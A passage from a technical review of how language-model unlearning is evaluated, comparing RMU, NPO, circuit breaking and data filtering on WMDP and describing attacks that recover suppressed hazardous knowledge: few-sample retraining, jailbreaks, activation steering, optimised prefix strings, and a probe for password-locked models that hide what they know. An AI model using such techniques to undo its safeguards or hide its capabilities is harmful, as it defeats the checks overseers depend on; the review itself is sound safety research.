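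The change ought to make the questions easier, because a virus is easy to reject as a description of a scar. The untreated Zephyr-7B generally scored higher, but the RMU model's overall accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, and its accuracy in college biology fell by almost 30 points. A variant of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse, scoring below chance in every reported category.

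The RMU model answered these questions accurately before the swap, so it had not lost the information about what a scar is. The swapped-in term disrupted its ability to use that information. This fits the way RMU inflates activations on hazardous text, since the model processes all four options before it outputs a letter. If RMU had only removed facts about viruses, the altered questions would have been easier for the RMU model too.

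A whole conversation can have the same effect. When Pan and Wang had RMU models discuss some WMDP questions before answering an MMLU question, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 55.2% to 23.0% and Zephyr's from 54.3% to 25.3%. After a conversation about sociology instead, Llama scored 60.9% and Zephyr 55.4%. *RA²* (2026), which tries to reduce such damage, includes tests with an altered option and with a hazardous question placed before a harmless one.

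WMDP's questions and answer options are full of terms like virus names. A model that can't answer a question about scars with one virus name in it would probably fail most of WMDP whether or not it still had the facts. The disruption is large enough by itself to explain RMU's low scores, although it doesn't show that the facts survived.

Jang and colleagues found that removing technical terms from the question didn't help. On Zephyr, RMU scored 30.7% both with and without them. But the answer options seem to have kept their technical terms, and Thaker and colleagues' result shows that one term in one option can be enough to lower the score. The two findings are therefore not necessarily in conflict.

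### When the ranking changes with the format

The question format can change which method looks better. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking did slightly better than data filtering at keeping scores low on the robust multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better on the cloze questions. The differences were small, but a developer who ran only one of these tests would have picked a different method depending on which one they ran.

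The order reversed in the same way when the researchers attacked the models by altering their activations to draw out correct answers. Circuit breaking with added adversarial training held up better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering held up better on cloze questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple choice but not in cloze. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for choosing among options. That seems plausible, because an attack that restored knowledge should also have raised the cloze scores.

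A multiple-choice prompt contains plenty of technical text for circuit breaking to disrupt and plenty of cues that a filtered model can use to guess. Either effect could produce the reversal even if the two models contained the same number of facts.

The methods differ in how much their effect depends on the form of the question. Rejection tuning and DPO depend on it most, because they mainly teach a model to refuse prompts like those in their training data. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular words, and their effect weakens when the answer takes another form or someone asks again. ELM's effect largely disappears with a change that leaves the question itself untouched. The effects of RMU and circuit breaking mostly survive rewording, but RMU's depends heavily on whether hazardous terms are present, and circuit breaking's may too, since it also disrupts activations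 on such text. Only data filtering doesn't rely on the model reacting to a prompt. Filtered models score higher on multiple-choice questions than on cloze questions, mostly because the options help them guess.

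## What do models write when they are asked open questions?

Even when a WMDP question is reworded or its options are shuffled, the model still chooses among four given answers. A person who wanted help with a weapon would ask for an explanation, which the model would have to write. Direct comparisons of what unlearned models choose and what they write are harder to find than multiple-choice scores. Most of these comparisons also use a stand-in for hazardous help, such as short factual answers or refusal counts.

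### One set of questions in three formats

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, made the most direct comparison. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the original, one treated with RMU and one treated with NPO. Each version got the first 100 questions from the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, in three formats. For a question about the gas that makes bread dough rise, with the answer "B. Carbon dioxide", the formats would work like this:

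- CHOOSE: the model is right if B is more probable than A, C and D. This is ordinary letter scoring.
- OPTION: the model is right if B is more probable than every other token in its vocabulary, so that it would actually write the letter.
- GENERATE: the model is right if it writes "Carbon dioxide" when software takes the most probable token at each step.

For each question, Feng and colleagues used software to search for the shortest string of extra tokens that made the model answer correctly when added after the question. They counted the question as a success if the string was shorter than a limit set for that format. The search could use 5 extra tokens for CHOOSE and OPTION, and 20 for GENERATE. If a very short string is enough to get the right answer, the model was presumably close to giving it anyway.

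The table shows how the success rates of the treated models compared with those of the original.

| Format | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| OPTION | Much lower | Much lower |
| GENERATE | Lower on biology and cybersecurity | Higher, in most cases |

RMU and NPO look about equally good when scored only on the letters the model chooses. In written answers, however, RMU made the right answer harder to get from the model, while NPO tended to make it easier than it had been before unlearning.

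The small differences under CHOOSE probably mean little. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each extra token can carry about 15 bits of information, or about 75 bits for five. Specifying one of four letters takes only two bits, so the search could probably have pushed almost any model towards the right letter, whatever the model knew.

For GENERATE, the paper also reports a measure that takes the length of the answer into account, the adversarial compression ratio:

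$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the right answer and $|x^*|$ is the number in the shortest added string that produces it. If four added tokens produce a ten-token answer, the ratio is 2.5. A lower ratio means the answer is harder to produce. The table gives the medians, including those for a second NPO model that Feng and colleagues trained to forget cybersecurity instead of biology.

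| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| RMU (biology and cybersecurity) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| NPO (biology) | 1.58 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| NPO (cybersecurity) | 2.00 | 1.63 | 2.75 |

RMU again did best, halving the biology ratio and leaving chemistry, which it was not supposed to affect, unchanged. NPO was poorly targeted. The model it trained to forget cybersecurity lost more on biology than on cybersecurity, and lost less on cybersecurity than the model trained to forget biology did.

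By this measure, NPO made biology answers harder to bring out, but the success rates suggest that it made them easier, and both can be true. Suppose that ten questions each have a ten-token answer. In the original model, four extra tokens bring out six of the answers, and nothing brings out the other four. In the NPO model, six extra tokens bring out nine of them. The success rate rises from 60% to 90%, but the median ratio of answer tokens to extra tokens falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. Whether NPO made written answers more accessible therefore depends on how one measures access.

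Feng and colleagues don't explain why NPO raised the success rate. In another of their experiments, the NPO model was trained on multiple-choice questions, while the RMU model was trained on running text. If they used the same models here, NPO may mostly have taught the model to avoid certain answer letters. That would explain why the model could still write out answers, but not why those answers became easier to elicit.

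The samples are also small and not random. Each is the first 100 questions in a file, and with 100 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. More importantly, the search is given the right answer in advance, which a user wouldn't have. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking of unlearning methods can change with the format, but much weaker evidence that an NPO model would give hazardous answers to someone who simply asked for them.

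### When the letters come back and the written answers don't

In the same paper, Feng and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, where a model did better at choosing letters than at writing answers. They used an automated attack to find a single string of text to put in front of every question. With this prefix, an unlearned model's letter accuracy on the biology questions rose to 53.9%, close to the original model's, but only 26.3% of its written answers were right.

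An evaluator who saw only the letters would conclude that the prefix had recovered most of the lost knowledge. Here the multiple-choice score overstates what the model can write, whereas for the NPO model it may have understated it. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained unlearned models further. Letter accuracy tended to return to the original level, but accuracy under answer-text scoring did not, especially for NPO. (They also argue that such attacks can bring in new information, which is a separate objection to recovery tests.)

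Part of the gap of almost 28 points comes from guessing. A model that picks the right letter 53.9% of the time knows about 38.5% of the answers, if it guesses the rest at random. A model is very unlikely to write the right answer by luck, so the 26.3% on written answers would need hardly any correction, and the gap would shrink to about 12 points.

That assumes the model was writing freely. Feng and colleagues describe the lower score as a check of open-ended answers, but in a caption they call the task "maximum text generation", which is close to their name for answer-text scoring. Under answer-text scoring, 26.3% would be roughly what guessing gives, whereas a model that can write a quarter of the answers correctly still has a good deal of knowledge.

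### Refusing to write but still choosing correctly

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, a method from October 2026, separates the two abilities more sharply. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, wanted to suppress hazardous requests without harming legitimate ones that use the same vocabulary. The main version of the method works as follows:

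1. Run harmless technical requests through the model and record the activations in the last quarter of its layers.
2. Find the directions that account for most of the activity, typically 95%, and put them off limits.
3. Train the model to make hazardous cybersecurity text less probable, allowing only changes that leave the protected directions alone.

Ronchetti tested four small models on 519 pairs of requests, each made up of a hazardous request and a harmless one from the same field. In the main experiment, the number of hazardous requests Qwen3.5-4B complied with fell by 91.4%, from 93 (17.92%) to 8 (1.54%). Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%.

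The next table covers all four models. The compliance figures are calculated from the paper's results. The Qwen figures differ from the headline numbers because they come from a separate evaluation.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Compliance with hazardous requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 22.5% → 3.9% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 30.6% → 23.3% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
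| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 98.8% → 99.6% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 78.0% → 66.9% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Compliance here means only that the model did not refuse. Nobody graded whether its answers were correct or useful, so the 91.4% measures how often the model answered rather than its ability. SmolLM3's results support this interpretation, since it hardly ever refused before or after the treatment. Ronchetti suggests that making technical text less probable strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, and SmolLM3 would have had no such tendency to strengthen.

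The refusals were also fairly easy to weaken. When Ronchetti put one harmless question and its answer before each hazardous request, the treated Qwen complied 15.80% of the time, close to the untreated model's 17.92% on direct requests. But the same example raised the untreated model's rate to 37.38%.

Granite is the most worrying of the four for anyone who relies on WMDP. Its cybersecurity score fell to 28.1%, about what a model would get by guessing most answers and knowing a few harmless ones, yet it still complied with two thirds of the hazardous requests. Its MMLU score also fell by 20 points, however, and a model that damaged may comply with a request but write nonsense.

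#### What help is left in a choice?

After treatment, Qwen mostly won't write hazardous answers but can still pick them out. Ronchetti points out that someone who has already narrowed a problem to a few options could ask the model which one is right.

The model's ability to choose among given options is probably not worth much to a beginner, who usually doesn't know what the plausible options are. The model's choice also comes with no explanation of what to do next. The model gets about half of the WMDP questions wrong and doesn't reliably show which ones. After correcting for guessing, we can estimate that it knows about 31% of the answers.

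An expert could get more out of the model, because someone who is stuck between two approaches may need only a hint and can judge whether the model's choice makes sense. The value of an unreliable hint also depends on how hard it is to check. In cybersecurity, a person can often test an idea by running some code, while in biology a wrong choice could waste weeks of laboratory work.

The bigger concern is that Qwen still has the knowledge. A method that gets around its refusals might also bring back written help, and nothing about its WMDP score suggests otherwise. The high multiple-choice score is the better warning in this case, even though it overstates the help an ordinary user would get by asking directly.

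### Evidence that writing and recognising can separate

A study of pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero, suggests that producing harmful text can depend on different weights from understanding it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight $W$ a score:

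$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$, so a weight with a strongly negative score $I(W)$ helps produce the answer. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

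The pruned models gave much less help with harmful requests, even under strong jailbreaks. They could still recognise such requests and explain what made them harmful, and they kept most of their performance on tests of general knowledge. More refusals don't fully explain the drop, because when Orgad and colleagues also disabled the models' ability to refuse, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

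Pruning the weights that mattered for malware also made the models produce less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. Forgetting facts about malware could hardly have caused this, so the pruning must have damaged something more general than knowledge of one subject. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, though some retrained models only imitated the form of a harmful answer.

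This is only indirect evidence about WMDP, because Orgad and colleagues did not test the pruned models on it. Explaining why malware is dangerous takes less technical knowledge than answering an exam question about how it works. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same technique on factual knowledge, they couldn't separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities in the same way. Still, if the pruned models kept their technical knowledge, they would do well on WMDP but write little of use to an attacker.

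Performance can be measured more cleanly in mathematics, though the subject is harmless. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematical problems and then tried to make it forget geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. They compared gradient ascent on all the weights with a version that changed only selected weights. They counted how many of 150 problems the model solved in writing, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct working and the correct final answer.

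| Method | Problems solved | Probability per token of the working | Probability per token of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights | 45 → 37 | 1% lower | 8% higher |
| All weights | 45 → 22 | 13% lower | 165% higher |

The percentages are converted from average changes in log-probability. With the stronger treatment, the model solved half as many problems as before, but the correct final answers became more than twice as probable per token. With the milder treatment, the model failed eight problems it had previously solved, and the correct answer did not become less probable for any of them.

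A test that scored only the text of the final answer would not have detected the loss at all. One possible reason is that the researchers measured the answer's probability after giving the model the correct working, which is the usual way to score a solution. Copying a number from finished working is much easier than doing the working. Some multiple-choice tests likewise supply the hard part and require the model only to recognise the result.

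### Models that can't write about anything

A model may fail open questions on biology because it has lost the ability to write sentences. A free-generation test in *RA²* shows this. The test used 500 prompts containing hazardous terms and 500 containing hazardous questions, but the question the model had to answer was always harmless. Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. GradDiff, one of the methods in the table, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU-LAT is RMU with extra training against attacks.

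| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous term in the question | Hazardous question placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.00 | 27.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 15.25 | 18.13 |
| RMU-LAT | 9.87 | 5.48 |
| *RA²*'s own method | 16.24 | 20.99 |

Even the original model scores low, because ROUGE-L penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the references. But a score of exactly zero means the answers shared essentially no wording with the references.

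GradDiff also broke down on prompts without hazardous content. Its score was again 0.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully when a question invites a common misconception. The original model scored 34.8. But on multiple-choice tests, GradDiff scored 27.6% on WMDP biology and 50.8% on MMLU, compared with the original's 63.7% and 58.1%. An evaluator who saw only those four multiple-choice scores would probably think that GradDiff had removed the hazardous biology knowledge with a tolerable loss of general knowledge.

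In one example from the paper, researchers asked the models which pigment makes plants green. The model treated with gradient ascent answered with a string of punctuation marks. The RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll, but it wrote gibberish when the researchers added an introduction that mentioned biosecurity. So an RMU model can usually write coherently, but its writing breaks down when the prompt contains certain kinds of words.

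Broken text doesn't help an attacker, so these models are safe in a narrow sense, but it isn't evidence that they have lost the knowledge.

### Asking the open question differently, or more often

Answers to open questions also depend on how the questions are worded. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) had four models unlearn facts about Harry Potter and US senators using two methods. The first, WHP, trains the model to continue prompts on the topic with generic text. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's other outputs close to those of the original model. A panel of language models judged whether the written answers were factually correct.

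The researchers then rewrote prompts to mention more or fewer names that have many connections to the rest of the topic, while trying to keep the meaning the same. For example, they might replace "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The table gives the share of factually correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | WHP | Gradient ascent with penalty |
|---|---|---|
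| More connected names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer connected names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

A developer using WHP could therefore report that the model had forgotten most of the facts or that it remembered most of them, depending on the prompts. Naming the bill makes a question easier, which may explain part of the rise in recall under WHP, but it can't explain why the same change lowered recall under gradient ascent. These facts are about novels and politicians, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, but one set of open questions isn't enough to establish what a model can write.

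Users can also ask the same question many times. Most tests of unlearning take the most probable token at every step, so the model always gives the same answer, but chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that this randomness can produce a suppressed answer, because once the model happens to choose the answer's first token, the remaining tokens may become much more probable.

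If each attempt has a probability $p$ of revealing the answer, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one leak is about 15% in 16 attempts and 72% in 128. Averaging over single attempts would still give a leak rate of only 1%. Reisizadeh and colleagues criticize earlier work for using random sampling but measuring leakage one answer at a time.

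Asking a model the same question repeatedly is more informative for written answers than for multiple-choice answers, because random guessing soon hits the right letter but rarely produces a correct technical explanation. However, a user who gets 128 different answers still has to work out which one is right, so the formula overstates the practical benefit to a novice.

### Knowledge in the reasoning before the answer

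Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. *REDaCT* (2026) calls this text the reasoning trace and defines successful unlearning as removing the forgotten information from both the trace and the answer. A method that trains only on final answers may leave the trace unchanged.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that 19.7% of its evaluation samples still had sensitive information in the reasoning trace after unlearning. The leaks included new facts or inferences relevant to the question, and they could appear in the trace even when the final answer did not contain them. Suppressing the tokens that models use to begin or continue their reasoning was not enough to stop the leaks.

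Ordinary letter scoring records a reasoning model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. It therefore can't detect that a model scoring 25% might still reach the right answer if it could reason first.

Evaluators usually split a model's output into reasoning and answer, and treat a difference between the two as a sign that the weights still contain the forgotten material. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) argues that the difference doesn't prove this by itself, and that simply splitting the output is an unreliable test for reasoning models.

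That is a good objection to claims about what the weights contain. It matters less to someone who can read the trace, because correct hazardous information is useful to them wherever it came from. The leak is less of a problem for as long as a company can keep the trace hidden.

### The four combinations

Multiple-choice and written results can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table use different measures of writing, so they are not directly comparable. The examples are weakest for a low multiple-choice result with a high written one, the combination that would make a chance score most misleading. Granite's compliance doesn't show how good its answers were, and the NPO model gave its answers only with the help of a search that had been given those answers in advance. Neither is a clear case of a model that scores at chance on WMDP and then writes accurate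 hazardous help for someone who asks.

| Multiple-choice result | Written result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | High | Untreated SmolLM3-3B scored 42.7% on WMDP cybersecurity and complied with 98.8% of hazardous requests (Ronchetti). |
| Well above chance | Low | Qwen3.5-4B after Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning scored 48.0% and complied with 1.5% of direct requests (Ronchetti). |
| Near chance, or much reduced | High | Granite-4.2-3B after the same treatment scored 28.1% and complied with 66.9%. NPO lowered success under OPTION but tended to raise it under GENERATE (Feng and colleagues). |
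| Near chance | Low | Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent scored 27.3% on WMDP biology and wrote punctuation in reply to a harmless question (*RA²*). |

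## Is the knowledge gone, or can it be brought back?

A model that scores at chance and can't write sensibly about a topic may have lost the facts, or it may still have them and be unable to use them. Researchers can check for leftover knowledge by training the model a little further and testing it again, a method called relearning. If a little unrelated text restores the model's WMDP score, the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased, because the text couldn't have taught the answers. Text that contains the answers makes a much poorer test, because even a model that never had the knowledge could learn it from the text.

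A failed attempt to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another method might have worked. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard that reflects this. It counts unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers much of the lost accuracy, provided that the method either leaves the weights unchanged or changes them using data that has little to do with the target knowledge.

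### Recovery from a few samples

Łucki and colleagues took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and made two more versions, one with NPO and one with DPO. The DPO version was a comparison, since nobody expects refusal training to remove knowledge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the treated versions' scores, in percent.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
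| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Retrained on 5 forget-set samples (best result) | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Retrained on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| A small share of the weights set to zero | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Altered activations, same weights | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| An optimised string before each question, same weights | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Five samples from the forget set brought the RMU model to within two points of the original. Those samples might have contained a few of the answers, so the retain-set result is more informative. Ten samples of harmless text brought the model to 61.6%. (Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4% as a retain-set result, but it belongs to the forget set. The slip makes little difference, because the two figures are so close.)

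By the guessing formula, a score of 29.9% corresponds to about 83 known answers and 61.6% to about 621, a gain of 538. The ten samples had at most 1,024 tokens each, so for the model to have learned those 538 answers from them, they would have had to contain one every 19 tokens on average, on topics that the retain set was meant to exclude.

Some of the gain must come from cues in the options, which the model could use again once it could process the text. But O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored only about 40%, and always choosing the longest option scores 42% to 46%. An intact Zephyr-7B without the hazardous knowledge might do somewhat better than either, but it would be a strange coincidence if cues alone brought it within three points of its original score.

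The cybersecurity score also recovered. RMU had lowered it from 42.6% to 27.7%, and retraining on five forget-set samples raised it to 41.7%. The retrained RMU models' MMLU scores changed by no more than about a point.

On this evidence, RMU was no harder to undo than ordinary refusal training, and it was easier to undo on biology. NPO held up better against most of the methods, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign of deeper unlearning. Their NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model. All three versions recovered fully with 1,000 retain-set samples.

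Two other groups found similar weaknesses. According to Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger (2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*) retrained models on part of the unlearned material, and RMU and two other methods failed to keep the rest suppressed, even where the two parts had no direct connection. Che and colleagues (2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*) attacked eight removal methods and found all of them vulnerable, though O'Brien and colleagues report that circuit breaking held up best.

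### Do the written answers come back as well?

Most of these figures come from letter scoring, so they show a recovery in the same kind of score that unlearning had lowered. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined written answers. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the subjects, and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs that didn't directly answer any test question. They retrained unlearned models on this text and asked them 70 WMDP questions with the options removed. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 10.

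The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92.

| Unlearning method | Written score after unlearning | Written score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| GradDiff | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |
| RMU | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| RMU, with relearning aimed at the damaged layer | 1.89 | 4.84 |

The first three models regained more than four fifths of what they had lost. Those three had unlearned through a small set of added weights, a method that Hu and colleagues found especially easy to reverse. But changing all the weights didn't prevent recovery either, and a model treated that way with gradient ascent went from 1.27 to 6.2.

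The grades need some caution because GPT-4 was judging how well a response addressed the question, and a fluent, general response can score well on that. One relearned model got 6 out of 10 for an essay on smart-home security that was mostly no more technical than a magazine article. The original model's answer got 7. An average of 5 therefore means the model was writing relevant text again, but it doesn't show that the model could give accurate technical help.

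In the unusual case of RMU, ordinary relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, against 51.8% for the original model. This recovered 83% of the lost accuracy but only 9% of the lost writing score, and most of the model's written answers were still one token repeated over and over. Relearning aimed at the layer that RMU had damaged reversed this pattern, raising the written score to 4.84 but multiple-choice accuracy to only 40.3%.

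So an evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have recovered the score, but the model still couldn't have explained anything. Łucki and colleagues saw something similar with their optimised strings. The strings that restored the most multiple-choice accuracy didn't necessarily restore the model's ability to converse, and with other strings it conversed again but often gave wrong and overconfident answers. A restored multiple-choice score is good evidence that knowledge survived, but it doesn't measure how much useful help the model can give again.

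Recovery also depended on the text used for retraining. After unlearning by gradient ascent, multiple-choice accuracy was 24.7%. Hu and colleagues raised it to 47.8% with relevant general text in English and to 43.8% with similar text in German, but gibberish left it at 25.1%. Feng and colleagues found that models relearned from fewer samples when the new text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. A developer who tried only ineffective text could easily report that accuracy had not recovered.

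All of this can also apply to models whose weights are unpublished, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Hu and colleagues count those customers among the possible attackers. After fine-tuning, a prompt filter could still block the hazardous questions.

### The test may be teaching the answers

Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test can put new information into the model. If it does, a rising score might reflect what the model learned during the test, and even perfect unlearning would appear to fail.

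Feng and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. They produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 of these authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 then did significantly better on questions it had not seen. Feng and colleagues treat the unseen questions as being about different people, so the training should not have helped. They attribute the improvement to spurious correlations between the questions. This is plausible because Easley and Farquhar found TOFU options easy to guess with no knowledge of the authors. Phi-1.5 may also have learned how to take a multiple-choice test.

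Either way, accuracy rose even though there was no suppressed knowledge to recover. This is a serious problem for any recovery test that retrains a model on exam questions. Łucki and colleagues retrained their NPO and DPO models this way, so some of the gains in those two columns may come from practice. They retrained the RMU model on ordinary text, so the problem is less serious for that result.

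The second argument concerns the optimised string that raised the RMU model to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues round the test up to 1,300 questions and the accuracy to 55%. At two bits per answer, the right answers would need

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits}$$

The string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\ \text{bits}$$

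In principle, the string could have encoded every answer the model got right. The 55% score overstates how much the string had to encode, because it includes lucky guesses and answers the RMU model already knew. By the guessing formula, the string had to supply only about 407 further answers, or roughly 800 bits.

The string has room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contains them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six four-option questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also compared the treated model's activations with the original model's, which added information, but only about those six questions. It is hard to see how answers to the other 1,267 could have got into the string. A general change that switched off RMU's disturbance would help with all of them.

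Feng and colleagues did run a direct test, and I think it is better evidence than the arithmetic.

Researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then used that copy and seven of the questions to optimise a string for the ordinary model. The string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, or by about 177 questions. This model had never undergone unlearning, so there was no suppression to undo. Seven questions can't have taught it 177 answers, so the string probably helped in a more general way, such as by improving its use of cues or of the answer format. Either way, a string can add 14 points without reviving suppressed knowledge, which matters to an evaluator because the RMU model's whole gain from its string was 24 points.

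The objection therefore considerably weakens the results from optimised strings and somewhat weakens those from retraining on multiple-choice questions. It has much less effect on the results from the ten samples of ordinary text.

### Models with nothing to recover

Researchers can find out whether retraining itself teaches a model what it needs for the test by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model's score also rises, the retraining is teaching it. If only the unlearned model improves, the knowledge was probably there all along.

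O'Brien and colleagues took filtered models, which had never been trained on the flagged documents, and circuit-broken models, and trained both on WikiText, which has no special connection to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics did not change. The filtered models evidently didn't learn the answers, or a trick for guessing them, from WikiText, so the knowledge that came back in the circuit-broken models must have been there before. O'Brien and colleagues did not run this comparison on RMU, but it also works by disturbing activations, as circuit breaking does.

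Practice with the exam format can't explain much in these models either, since it added only about two points. But the attack on activations described earlier supports Feng and colleagues, because it raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar control with harmless material. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. Next they retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so the new text never included "Mark". How well the model recovered the pair depended on how often the pair had appeared in the original lists.

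| Times the pair appeared | Pair produced after the longest relearning |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

A Llama 2 7B that had never learned the lists produced the missing name 0% of the time, with or without the same retraining, so the relearning text did not supply the answer in this experiment. But the bottom row of the table suggests that a technical detail that appeared only once or twice in a model's training data might not return under this kind of test, and we couldn't tell from that failure whether the detail was gone.

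O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and found substantial resistance throughout. They say earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps. This is a harsh test because the forget set includes the papers behind the questions, so any gain could have been new learning. The resistance has limits, though. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could train for longer.

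### Reading recognition from inside the model

Retraining changes the model. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to detect hidden knowledge without changing the model. The idea comes from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

The method starts from questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each question $q$, the software records the activations $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of every option $j$. It then computes the average difference between the correct option $c$ and the wrong ones:

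$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,c}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq c}x_{q,j}\right)$$

where $K$ is the set of known questions and $n$ is the number of options. On a new question, the option whose activations point furthest along $w$ counts as the one the model recognises.

Dingeto compared models that hide knowledge with models that had undergone unlearning. One of the hiding models was password-locked, meaning it answered properly only when the prompt contained a password. The table gives the share of questions on which the method picked the right answer. The last column gives the same figure for questions whose answers the model never knew.

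| Model | Before treatment | After treatment | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, password-locked | – | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit-broken | – | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

The circuit-breaking result fits the relearning evidence. The answers were still readable inside the model, and O'Brien and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia articles was enough to bring such knowledge back.

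RMU is harder to reconcile with it. On Gemma and Qwen, the right answer became about as hard to read as an answer the model had never known. Dingeto calls a drop like this "evidence that the knowledge is gone and not held back at the output", but does not claim that the weights can't relearn it. Yet Łucki and colleagues almost completely restored Zephyr-7B after it had been treated with RMU. Recognition fell less on Zephyr-7B than on the other two models, but it still fell by about half, to 0.46.

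The two findings are compatible because the readout examines activations, which the model computes afresh for each question, while retraining draws on the weights. RMU changes the weights of only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. These changes disturb the activations and keep an answer from forming where a probe could find it, but they leave the later layers' weights intact. Łucki and colleagues recovered all the lost accuracy by correcting the activations at just those three layers. When they tried to read answers from the RMU model's internal layers without that correction, they got only 31.8% at the best layer. Li and colleagues had also found almost nothing with linear probes.

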